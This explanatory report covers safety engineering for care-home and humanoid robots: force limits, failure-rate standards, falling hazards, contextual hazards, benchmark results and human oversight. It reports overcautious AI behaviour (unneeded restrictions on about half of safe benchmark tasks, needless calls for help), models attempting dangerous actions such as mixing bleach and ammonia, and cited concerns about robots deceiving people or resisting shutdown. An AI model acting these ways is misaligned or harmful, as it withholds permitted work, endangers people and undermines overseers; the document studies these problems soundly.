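Here v is the robot's speed, m is the mass behind the blow and c is the stiffness of the body part. Suppose the care-home robot's arm acts like a mass of 6.5 kilograms, one of the weights on the researchers' pendulum, and the resident's chest compresses by 1 millimetre for every 25 newtons. At 1.0 metre per second, the peak force is about 400 newtons, nearly four times the proposed limit of 110 newtons for the breastbone. To stay below that limit, the arm has to move no faster than about 0.27 metres per second. Halving the speed halves the force, while halving the mass reduces it by only 29%. The model is rough, so engineers also measure collisions directly. Bricher and Müller measured them at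 five speeds, ten times each, even though their robot stopped automatically when it detected resistance.

### Whether the limits fit children and frail people

Behrens and colleagues set their pain limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as ISO/TS 15066 does for some of its own. In a group like the one they modelled, three quarters of the people would therefore feel pain before the force reached the limit. For a blunt blow to the temple, the proposed limit is 90 newtons. In their model, the median pain threshold for this blow is 62 newtons, and about one person in twenty would feel pain at 22 newtons or less. The estimate for the most sensitive people is uncertain because only 20 volunteers took part in that test.

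Slight pain isn't an injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that causes pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain also began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, but very few volunteers had even minor bruises after bearing as much pain as they could. The limits therefore seem reasonable for healthy factory workers.

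Care-home residents are very different from the volunteers in these studies. Behrens and colleagues accepted only people aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone with a health condition that could cause complications. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) covered 90 Korean men. An 85-year-old who takes blood thinners may bruise from a much weaker blow, and someone with little feeling in their feet may be injured without feeling pain. For care-home residents, the threefold margin between pain and injury could be much smaller or disappear.

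A person's height and posture also affect which limit applies. An arm at the height of an adult's thigh may be level with a small child's face. The proposed collision limit is 200 newtons for the thigh but 70 for the jaw muscle, and both figures come from adults. Seated residents' faces are also lower, so the care-home robot needs to use the head limits almost everywhere.

The limits also don't cover the danger of pushing someone over. A resident who weighs 50 kilograms and stands stiffly, with their weight centred 10 centimetres in front of their heels, would tip backwards under a steady push of about 41 newtons at a chest height of 1.2 metres. This force is half the proposed crushing limit for the breastbone. A healthy worker would step back, but a frail resident might fall and break a hip even though the contact itself didn't hurt.

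A care home shouldn't treat the pain limits as proof that contact is safe. The manufacturer can set much lower limits, pad the arm and have the robot stop before the handover, so that the resident reaches for the cup and controls the last few centimetres. This adds a few seconds per cup, which matters less in a care home than on a production line.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

Two standards rate safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, that is, in a way that leaves people unprotected. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from a to e, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, although machinery rarely needs level 4.

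| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Worst case allowed | Comparable safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in about 1 year | None |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | One in about 11 years | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | One in about 38 years | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | One in about 114 years | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | One in about 1,140 years | 3 |

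The years in the table assume that the robot runs day and night.

ISO 13849-1 has a chart for choosing the level a function needs, based on whether the injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. For a robot that could seriously injure someone and has people around it all day, the chart gives level d if those people are workers who can step aside, and level e if they are residents who can't. Level e allows only a tenth as many dangerous failures as level d.

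The rating applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the controller to the brakes. If each part fails dangerously 4 times in 10 million hours, each meets level d, but together they fail 12 times in 10 million hours and the function drops to level c. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit, Agility's two-legged warehouse robot, has a safety controller for functions that meet level d. A buyer would also need the ratings of the sensors and of whatever stops the robot.

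Dangerous failures also become more frequent as a fleet grows. Five hundred robots that each work 5,000 hours a year work 2.5 million hours in total, so a function that only just meets level d could fail dangerously two or three times a year across the fleet. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because someone would also have to be in the robot's way before the fault was detected.

### Why a learned model is hard to rate

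Engineers usually calculate these failure rates from data on parts, such as roughly how long a relay lasts, what share of faults the controller detects by itself, and how likely two duplicate parts are to fail together. For software mistakes, the standards rely on careful specification, review and testing.

A learned model fits this approach badly. The computer that runs it can wear out, and engineers can rate it in the usual way, but the model can also miss a person when every part is working. How often this happens depends on who is in front of the camera, what they are wearing and how they are standing, so the failure rate can differ between buildings. There is also no written rule for detecting people that a reviewer could check.

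A model's error rate on single images doesn't show how reliably it detects people over time, because its misses are unlikely to be random. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the model missed a person in one image out of 10,000, and the misses were random, the next image would nearly always correct the mistake a tenth of a second later. But a resident lying on the floor under a blanket looks the same in the next image, and probably also to a second camera that uses the same model. Bricher and Müller found that one of their methods couldn't identify a person at all in certain poses. They describe their system as a feasibility study and say that it still needs safety certification before factories use it.

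Testing alone would take too long to show that a safety function meets level d. To be 95% confident, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years with one robot. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if their safety functions had never failed dangerously, this record would support only level a.

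The care-home robot avoids much of this problem because its safety controller is separate from the learned model. The controller can use a laser scanner with a known failure rate and stop the robot when anything comes too close. The scanner can't tell a resident from a laundry trolley, so the robot will sometimes stop unnecessarily, but it doesn't have to recognise people to protect them. Even a perfectly reliable scanner can't prevent contextual hazards, which depend on details such as whether the cup contains hot tea.

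### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot falls when it loses power because it has to keep adjusting its joints to balance, whereas a wheeled robot with a wide base normally stays upright. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives an average height of 163 centimetres and weight of 66 kilograms for current humanoids. It warns that a falling robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person.

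A simple estimate treats the robot as a rigid pole that tips over. From a 5-degree lean, it takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, and its head lands at about 7 metres per second. A real robot might crumple and land more slowly. Its head can still strike someone 1.6 metres from its feet, beyond the 1.4-metre separation distance in the worked example. The separation formula assumes that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. To cover a fall, engineers would have to add the robot's height to the separation distance, which gives about 3 metres.

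Agility's earlier Digit robots already had an emergency stop that kept the motors running until the robot could stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Engineers call this a category 1 stop, while a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. The earlier models still had to work behind barriers.

On 15 September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Depending on how it detects the person, it can also stand still or move out of the way. Claims Journal adds that the robot uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

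Kneeling makes sense because it leaves the robot less far to fall, but it takes time. If Digit 5 needed two seconds to kneel, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before it finished. The robot would have to detect them from further away, which may not be possible at a blind corner. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with another company, FORT Robotics, on systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. A wall-mounted sensor, for example, could detect someone approaching the corner before the robot can see them. The two companies also plan a pendant that lets a person stop the robot.

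Kneeling also requires power, working joints and working balance software. If a wheeled robot's battery fails, its brakes can hold it in place, which is fairly safe. A balancing robot can't kneel without power, so its manufacturer has to provide backup power and make the balance controller as reliable as a safety function, or make sure nobody is within falling distance. Digit 5 won't ship until 2027, so there is no accident record yet to show how well its approach works.

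For a care home, wheels are the better choice unless the robot has to climb stairs. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots. A wheeled robot on a ramp can still tip over if it stretches out its arm while holding a heavy load, but the manufacturer can calculate when this will happen and limit the arm's reach.

### Which standard covers which robot

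No single safety standard covers every robot that works near people. Which one applies depends on how the robot moves and where it works.

| Robot and place | Main safety standard |
|---|---|
| Industrial robot arm in a factory | ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2, 2025 edition |
| Industrial robot arm that shares space with workers | ISO 10218-2, with ISO/TS 15066 from 2016 |
| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 |
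| Other mobile robot on an industrial site | ISO 26058-1, in draft |
| Balancing robot on an industrial site | ISO 25785-1, in draft |
| Wheeled service robot in a care home or private house | ISO 13482 |
| Balancing robot in a care home or private house | ISO 13482 in principle, but no standard specifically for balancing robots |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes much of the shared-workspace material from ISO/TS 15066, and both are for industrial workplaces. The care-home robot falls under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, but not medical devices. ISO began revising that standard to cover service robots more broadly, so a care home should check which edition a manufacturer's certificate refers to. The home can also use the force limits in ISO/TS 15066, but those limits are for workers.

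No existing standard fully covered balancing robots in industrial settings. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the proposal for a new standard, states that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industrial settings. Automation World reports that Agility proposed the new standard. The company knows these machines well, but it also has a commercial interest in what the standard requires.

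The result, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft at stage 30.20 in June 2026, meaning the committee had started its consultation on the text. Formal voting and publication come later, so Digit 5 could go on sale before the standard is final. According to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay upright. It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it excludes robots that a person steers continuously. A second part will cover integrating the robots into a site.

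The draft for other industrial mobile robots was at an earlier stage in June 2026. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* lists it as a working draft at stage 20.60, the end of a comment period. This draft also excludes places such as private houses. Neither draft would cover a humanoid in a care home, where residents are less able than factory workers to get out from under a falling robot.

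China may set rules for such places sooner. A draft plan in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the Chinese industry ministry sought comments between 3 and 9 December 2026 on plans for several mandatory humanoid standards. One, prompted partly by the robots' use in elderly care and childcare, would set ethical design rules for the robot's whole life. Others would cover mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry was consulting on whether to start these projects, so manufacturers don't yet have new mechanical limits to design for.

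## Hazards that depend on the situation and on learned behaviour

A robot can keep to every speed, distance and force limit and still hurt someone. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that hands uncut blueberries to a one-year-old, who could choke on them. The handover can be slow and gentle, and a laser scanner would detect nothing unusual. In another of their examples, a robot asked to clean the kitchen mixes bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. People rarely warn a cleaner about this because they assume an adult knows it.

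Both are contextual hazards, which depend on what objects, people and instructions mean in a situation as well as on positions and forces. A heavy arm moving at 1.0 metre per second is a contact hazard to anyone in its path, but a cup of lukewarm tea is dangerous only to some people, such as residents who have trouble swallowing. They may need thickened drinks, because thin liquids can get into their lungs. The care-home robot could harm one of them by handing over ordinary tea with the same movement that was harmless at the previous armchair. To avoid this, it needs information about who is sitting there, what is in the cup and what that person's care plan allows.

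Older robots rarely had to make such distinctions. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the researcher Alexander Robey explains that shutting down at preset safety limits was often enough, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. But a robot can stay within its speed and force limits and still serve the wrong cup of tea.

### Contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors

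Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. They use "contextual hazards" broadly, to include collisions and excessive force.

Misalignment means that the robot's behaviour violates people's values even though the person giving the instruction meant no harm. The fault can lie in the plan. For example, if staff ask a care-home robot to keep the corridor clear, it might plan to move a resident's walking frame out of reach. The fault can also lie in the movement, as when a robot correctly decides to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes it. Sometimes the plan and the movement don't match. Sinha and colleagues also include longer-term dangers, such as robots that deceive people or resist being switched off because this helps them finish a task. The evidence they cite for these dangers comes mainly from AI systems without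 bodies.

Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot or attack it. They range from curious visitors who ask the robot to do something slightly unsafe, to see whether it will, to people who want to injure someone. Attackers can also tamper with training data, camera images or the network connection. The care home can expect curious visitors and should treat their requests as reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it depends on the manufacturer for protection against network attacks.

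The same accident can fit any of these groups. The robot may give a resident the wrong drink because it has no access to the care plan, because its model did not follow the plan, or because a visitor pretended to be a nurse. The assessors need to find out which, because the remedy is better information in the first case, a better model in the second, and a check on who is giving instructions in the third.

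### From physical to semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, which means avoiding dangerous positions and forces, from semantic safety, which means respecting common-sense rules about objects and people. They argue that the two lie on one spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judging whether an action is safe depends more on context, and more time passes between an unsafe action and the harm it causes. The table applies this to the care-home robot.

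| What the robot does | What it must know to avoid the harm | Likely delay before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drives into a resident's shin | Where the resident is | None |
| Hands over a cup of very hot tea | How hot the tea is and how firmly the resident can grip | Seconds |
| Leaves one resident's tablets on another's table | Whose tablets they are and who might take them | Minutes to hours |
| Puts a chilled meal on a warm shelf | That the food needs to stay cold | Hours to days |

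Hazards that depend more on context don't always take longer to cause harm. Recognising that two cleaning products are dangerous in combination takes a lot of knowledge, but the gas they produce can harm someone almost immediately. A robot that drips oil on the floor creates a simple physical hazard, but nobody may slip on the oil until the evening. Assessors should therefore estimate context dependence and delay separately. Context dependence shows what information the robot needs, and the delay is the time people have to correct its mistake. For example, a nurse on a medicine round might find tablets that a robot has misplaced.

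A long delay also makes the cause harder to trace. If a resident develops a lung infection on Thursday, staff may not connect it with a drink the robot delivered on Monday. The home's accident records could then look good even though the robot was making people ill.

### Fear, distress and privacy

Robots can also cause psychological harm. Sinha and colleagues point out that people may feel unsafe around a robot even if it never injures anyone. People feel safer when a robot's movement is legible, meaning they can tell early what it is going to do, and predictable, meaning it moves as they expect once they know its goal. Developers mostly train robot models to complete tasks, which doesn't necessarily make their movement legible or predictable.

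The care-home robot can stop from full speed in 20 centimetres. A resident in an armchair would therefore see it approach at 1.0 metre per second until less than half a second before it stopped. The stop may be safe, but the resident cannot know that it will happen. Driving the last 3 metres at 0.3 metres per second would add about 7 seconds to the trip and make it much clearer to the resident that the robot was going to stop.

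A robot's words and gestures can also cause distress. Sinha and colleagues mention rude remarks, dismissive body language and behaviour that acts out offensive stereotypes. They also cite a robot vacuum cleaner that, in 2020, recorded a woman on the toilet. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* lists emotional dependency among the risks. For example, a lonely resident who talks to the robot every day may be upset when the home replaces it.

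How safe people feel is a poor measure of how safe they are. A resident who trusts the robot too much may lean on its arm, while one who fears it may stop walking in the corridor and lose strength. Rachman and colleagues say people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour if they are to use it at all. Sinha and colleagues propose research on these problems but give no rates of psychological harm, so assessors can't look up how likely it is. They can ask residents and families, and staff can note who avoids the robot. Staff observations are especially important for residents with dementia, some of whom can't explain what frightened them.

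### How learned behaviour adds risk

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. These models can fail often, even on tasks they were trained for. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports on a real robot arm whose model had learned eight tabletop tasks from 510 demonstrations. The arm failed 254 of 399 attempts (64%).

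Unfamiliar surroundings make failures more likely and sometimes harder to detect. Engineers can add software that detects when an attempt is failing, but *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that they usually calibrate it on familiar conditions. New lighting in the care home's kitchen could therefore make the robot miss the cup and make the software less likely to detect the failure.

The model's confidence is not a reliable warning of failure. According to *CalVLA* (2026), a robot can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp, because imitating demonstrations doesn't teach a model to predict whether its attempt will succeed. If the care-home robot knocks over a cup of tea and closes its gripper on air, it may continue to the armchair and perform the handover without the cup, leaving tea on the kitchen floor where someone could slip on it.

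A robot's written plan can also be a poor guide to its movements. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) explains that training doesn't force the controller to rely on the planner's output, because the controller can usually use the images and the instruction directly. The robot may then move imprecisely or, as *Do What You Say* (2025) warns, pursue a different goal from the one in the plan. Similarly, in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), turning a driving model's written reasoning into nonsense only moderately changed how it drove. A plan that reads "keep clear of the walking frame" is therefore weak evidence that the robot will do so.

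Retraining can make a robot more dangerous while improving its performance. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained models only on the safe tasks, then tested one model on a real arm with a soft mannequin in place of the baby. It completed 46.0% of attempts at the safe tasks and 39.6% at the dangerous ones. For the baby pair, the rates were 89% and 82%.

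Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the robot turned back before doing anything dangerous. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell to 0.4%, and success on the safe tasks stayed about the same. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs whose safe and dangerous versions looked very similar. The models probably learned to recognise certain scenes more than they learned what made those scenes dangerous.

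An incapable robot can look safe in such tests because it drops things. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded how often a model reached the point just before harm. One model completed 33% of the dangerous simulated tasks but reached that point in 61%. If a manufacturer improves this model's grip, many of these near misses could become accidents, so tests after an update should include dangerous requests as well as ordinary deliveries.

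### Choosing a safe response: EmbodiSafety

A robot that recognises a hazard still has to decide what to do about it. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision with 1,632 samples set in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. The correct response to each sample is one of six possible responses.

| Response | When it is correct | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
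| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Bring a resident a towel |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | Someone asks the robot to pour tea over a resident |
| Clarify | Important information is missing | "Take Mary her drink", when two residents are called Mary |
| Constrain | The task is safe only with precautions | Carry tea with a lid on, away from walking frames |
| Recover | Something went wrong, but the robot can fix it safely | Pick up an empty plastic cup that it dropped |
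| Escalate | The situation needs a person | Call staff after spilling hot tea on someone |

The benchmark has two tracks. In the 1,092 snapshot samples, the model gets one image and chooses among the first four responses. In the 540 trajectory samples, it gets two to eight images in order and can also choose to recover or escalate. An answer counts as complete only if the model chooses the correct response, identifies any hazard and proposes a workable next action.

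Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best complete scores, 56.1% on snapshots and 61.5% on trajectories. It chose the correct response in about 72% of samples on each track and lost the remaining points on its explanations and proposed actions. Debatable samples explain only part of the gap, since three additional experts labelled a selection of the samples and their majority choice matched the official response in 94.0% of snapshots and 91.7% of trajectories.

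Most of Claude's mistakes were overcautious. It never accepted a harmful goal, and it went ahead in fewer than 5% of the cases where it should have refused, asked a question, taken a precaution or called a person. But it placed unnecessary restrictions on 49.2% of the safe snapshot tasks, and it called a person in 22.2% of the trajectories where the robot could have recovered by itself. If the 49.2% rate applied to the care home's 40 daily trips, staff would deal with about 20 needless refusals, questions or precautions a day. The real number would probably be lower, because fetching a towel looks less suspicious than many benchmark tasks.

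Training can change which of these errors a model makes without removing them. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples and roughly doubled its trajectory score, from 13.1% to 27.4%. But the model also called for a person unnecessarily in 55.6% of recoverable cases, up from 7.1%.

The scoring is lenient in that an answer can pass if it covers at least half of the precautions a task needs. An answer that included the lid but left out the walking frames could therefore get full marks for the tea example. No robot moves during the test, and the images come from video-generation software because many of the hazards are too dangerous to stage.

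### When the same models control a robot

A model that recognises a hazard in an image may still fail to avoid it when controlling a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave general-purpose models five dangerous tasks, first as written requests and then on a real two-armed robot. Six models refused 72% of the written requests, but only 18% of the 612 trials in which they controlled the position of the robot's grippers.

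One task was to pour ammonia and bleach into the same cup. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those. Sun and colleagues call this a reasoning failure, because the model identified the objects but didn't work out what would happen if they were mixed. In other trials, models misidentified an object, were unsure what it was, or understood the action and went ahead anyway.

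Only 12 of the 214 refusals came after the robot had begun the task. This is worrying for a care home, where a child may walk up to the robot when it is already halfway through a handover. The study had only five tasks with one wording each, so its percentages could change a lot with different requests.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, used a wider range of tasks in simulation, with 91 hazardous household scenes they built from safety standards and insurance surveys. In many scenes, the instruction sounds harmless and only the image shows the danger. For example, the robot is told to close a microwave door when a cat is in the way. When asked directly, ten of the twelve general-purpose models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the models controlled the simulated robot, they caused harm in 37.4% of attempts overall.

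The worst results came from poisoning hazards, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. Models caused harm in 61.1% of these attempts and mentioned the hazard in only 7.8%. In about half of all harmful attempts, the models mentioned neither the hazard nor the potential victim. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%, which suggests that some failures occurred because the models didn't apply knowledge they already had.

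In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) also found that models acted less safely when controlling a simulated robot than in chat, with unsafe actions rising from 14% to 47%. But the rise occurred only in the three models whose weights anyone can download. Results vary widely between tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10% of Alt's episodes in each setting but caused harm in 39.2% of attempts in the study by Chang and colleagues. The two tests used different tasks, prompts and robot controls, so neither figure measures the model's safety in general.

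### What a benchmark score shows about injuries

Suppose the care-home robot had the 37.4% harm rate from the simulated household scenes. The number of dangerous situations it created would still depend on how often its work involved hazards like those in the scenes. At 40 trips a day, it makes 14,600 a year. If one trip in 500 involved a comparable hazard, the robot would create about 11 dangerous situations a year. If one trip in 10,000 did, it would create about one every two years. The benchmark can't show which estimate is closer, because its designers chose the scenes for their hazards and not for how often such scenes occur.

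A dangerous situation may not injure anyone. Chang and colleagues count harm when the simulated objects reach a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, but they do not simulate the fire. In a real home, someone might remove the box in time. Benchmarks also leave out errors that develop over weeks with the same users. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no benchmark that measures how well real robots carry out real users' intentions over repeated sessions.

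Scores are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same test and for finding particular weaknesses. If a model repeatedly puts medicine near a simulated baby, the care home has a good reason to keep medicines away from the robot, even if it doesn't know how often injuries would result. A good score is weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because the home may contain hazards that the test doesn't.

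### When assessors can't list every hazard

Sinha and colleagues consider a complete list of common-sense safety rules infeasible, and a simple calculation supports this view. A care home with 50 residents, 200 kinds of object and 20 places to put them has 200,000 combinations of resident, object and place. One person working full time would need about two years to check them at one minute each. By then many residents would have new medicines or care plans, and the list would still leave out combinations of two objects, such as bleach and ammonia.

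Even a careful list can leave out hazards because of the tools used to make it. Chang and colleagues started with 57 possible kinds of hazard and kept 17. They removed some because a robot couldn't cause them by handling objects, and others, including chemical burns and gas leaks, because their simulator couldn't represent them. Software can suggest many more hazards, but it can't show that the list is complete.

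Assessors can still list broad types of harm, such as poisoning, choking, burns and fire, and then limit what the robot does. The care home could let it carry only ten kinds of item and deliver each item only to the resident who ordered it. This leaves 500 pairs of items and residents, which a nurse could check in a little over eight hours and update whenever a care plan changes. For anything else, including medicines and cleaning products, the robot would refuse or ask a member of staff. Assessors would need to consider separately whether that person can catch an error in time.

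The restriction makes the robot less useful to the home, which may have bought it so that residents could ask it for anything. The restriction works only if the robot identifies items and people correctly. A cup would be easier to identify from a code printed on its tray than from its appearance, and ordinary software could check the code against the approved list.

Some protections work even when the AI model is wrong. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for separating safety from the model's decisions, with zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Such zones prevent many contact injuries, but the robot can still hand a resident the wrong drink. A locked medicine cupboard protects just as dependably against a contextual hazard, because it keeps tablets the robot might misplace out of its reach.

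A second AI model that checks the first is a weaker protection. Chen and colleagues tested one that could block dangerous actions. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test but none of the hazards to property, and it wrongly blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Manufacturers also build checks into the robot's main models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a test of whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to detect people and stop is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Assessors can count such checks as extra protection but shouldn't accept a severe hazard on the grounds that a model will probably recognise it.

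## What human oversight of a robot consists of

If the care-home robot refuses an unfamiliar request or calls for help, a person has to decide what happens next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks. "Deliberate" means an organisation has given particular people this job and trained them for it. A nurse who happens to glance at the robot isn't overseeing it in this sense, even if the glance prevents an accident.

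### The tasks in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, lists what overseers of high-risk systems need to be able to do. Whether the Act classes a particular robot as high-risk depends partly on the EU's rules for machinery. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

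The European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Manufacturers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The table divides the overseer's work into six tasks.

| Task | Example in the care home |
|---|---|
| Understand the robot's limits | Staff know that the gripper can't tell hot tea from cold |
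| Monitor it | The remote supervisor notices that the robot has left its usual route |
| Resist over-reliance | A nurse still checks the name on the tray after months without a mistake |
| Interpret its output | Staff know whether a flashing light means "waiting for an answer" or "low battery" |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | A nurse carries the tea by hand because the corridor is crowded |
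| Stop it | Someone presses the emergency stop, and the robot halts in a safe state |

The legal text is weaker than the table on over-reliance. Manufacturers only have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. A nurse who knows about this bias can still hand over the wrong cup. The text on stopping is stricter because it requires the robot to halt in a safe state. A button that freezes the robot in a doorway with hot tea in its gripper isn't enough.

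Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, divided the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Only 27 directly addressed risks specific to AI, while the rest mostly concerned procedures and documents. But 8 of the 12 requirements in Article 14 directly addressed such risks, including automation bias, overseers who don't understand the system, and the lack of any way to stop it. The four people who classified the requirements were all AI engineers or researchers from the same institution, so lawyers might classify some differently.

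The list in Article 14 also has gaps. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that the list includes a requirement as specific as a stop button, but also an "understanding" of the system's limits, which could mean many things. They also note that it covers the system's output but not its input. A remote supervisor who sees only the plan "deliver tea to chair 4" can't tell that a smeared lens has blurred the robot's view of the chair.

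### Remote driving, safety functions and stepping aside

Oversight differs from remote driving, in which a person steers the robot from elsewhere and so does its task for it. *Attune* (2026) describes a range of jobs for robot operators, from direct control to monitoring machines that need very little help. If the care home's supervisor takes the controls to steer one robot around a puddle, nobody is watching the others until that robot is past it. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated vehicles, describes a proposal for control centres in which coordinating and driving are separate roles. Driving takes so much attention that US rules for small civilian drones allow one person to control only one aircraft at a time without a waiver, as *GURU* (2026) explains.

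A safety function, such as the protective stop when someone comes within 80 centimetres, works without human judgement. It is fast, but it won't stop the robot from delivering ordinary tea to a resident who needs thickened drinks. A nurse who sees the cup can take it away.

Being able to step aside lowers a person's own risk, but it isn't oversight either, because it gives nobody control over the robot. When a visitor moves out of its path, the robot keeps going, perhaps towards somebody in a wheelchair.

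### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. An overseer needs all four, but how much of each depends on the job.

An overseer must have real power to change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work provides none, however prominent it is. A care worker beside the robot can press the emergency stop, take the cup or move the resident, but can do none of these from behind a closed bathroom door. The remote supervisor can stop the robot only while the network connection works, and can't wipe up a spill. A visitor has some power if the emergency stop is within reach and clearly marked.

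Knowledge of the situation includes what the robot is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The care worker knows which residents have trouble swallowing but may not know where the robot is going next. The remote supervisor can see its planned route but misses much of what is happening around it. *Introducing ROADS* lists delay and the lack of sound and physical sensation among the difficulties of remote operation. A visitor may not know whether a stopped robot is faulty or waiting for someone to pass.

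Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. The care home's remote supervisor has much the same job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links this condition to job design and recommends stimulating tasks and some autonomy. While helping a resident out of bed, the care worker can't let go to press a button, and a visitor may freeze.

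An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving reasonable weight to other people's interests. Even well-meaning people can have goals that conflict with this aim. A night nurse may overlook a small fault because stopping the robot means making all its deliveries by hand. A remote supervisor whose employer counts completed deliveries has a reason to let a doubtful one continue. Sterz and colleagues add that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. Most visitors mean well, but a bored grandchild might press the stop button for fun.

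The home can't treat visitors as overseers, though it should make the emergency stop easy for them to find. The care worker and the remote supervisor can each make up for some of what the other lacks, but only if they can talk to each other. A supervisor who sees the robot take an open cup of tea out of the kitchen needs a quick way to reach the nurse in the lounge.

### The remote supervisor's time budget

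Even an overseer who meets all four conditions needs time to act. Suppose the care-home robot is moving at its top speed of 1.0 metre per second when its camera first shows something wrong. The table shows the estimated distance it travels before the remote supervisor can stop it.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the supervisor | 0.3 s | 0.3 m |
| The supervisor notices the problem | 2.0 s | 2.0 m |
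| The supervisor decides to stop the robot | 1.5 s | 1.5 m |
| The command arrives and the controller reacts | 0.2 s | 0.2 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.4 s | 0.2 m |
| Total | 4.4 s | 4.2 m |

The safety controller reacts in 0.1 seconds, so it can stop the robot within 0.3 metres. A care worker who takes one second to notice the problem and another to press the emergency stop would stop it in about 2.3 metres.

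Slowing the robot shortens its stopping distance much more than a faster network would. At 0.3 metres per second, it would travel only 1.2 metres before stopping, instead of 4.2. Eliminating the transmission delay would save only about 40 centimetres, because the robot covers 3.5 of the 4.2 metres while the supervisor notices the problem and decides what to do.

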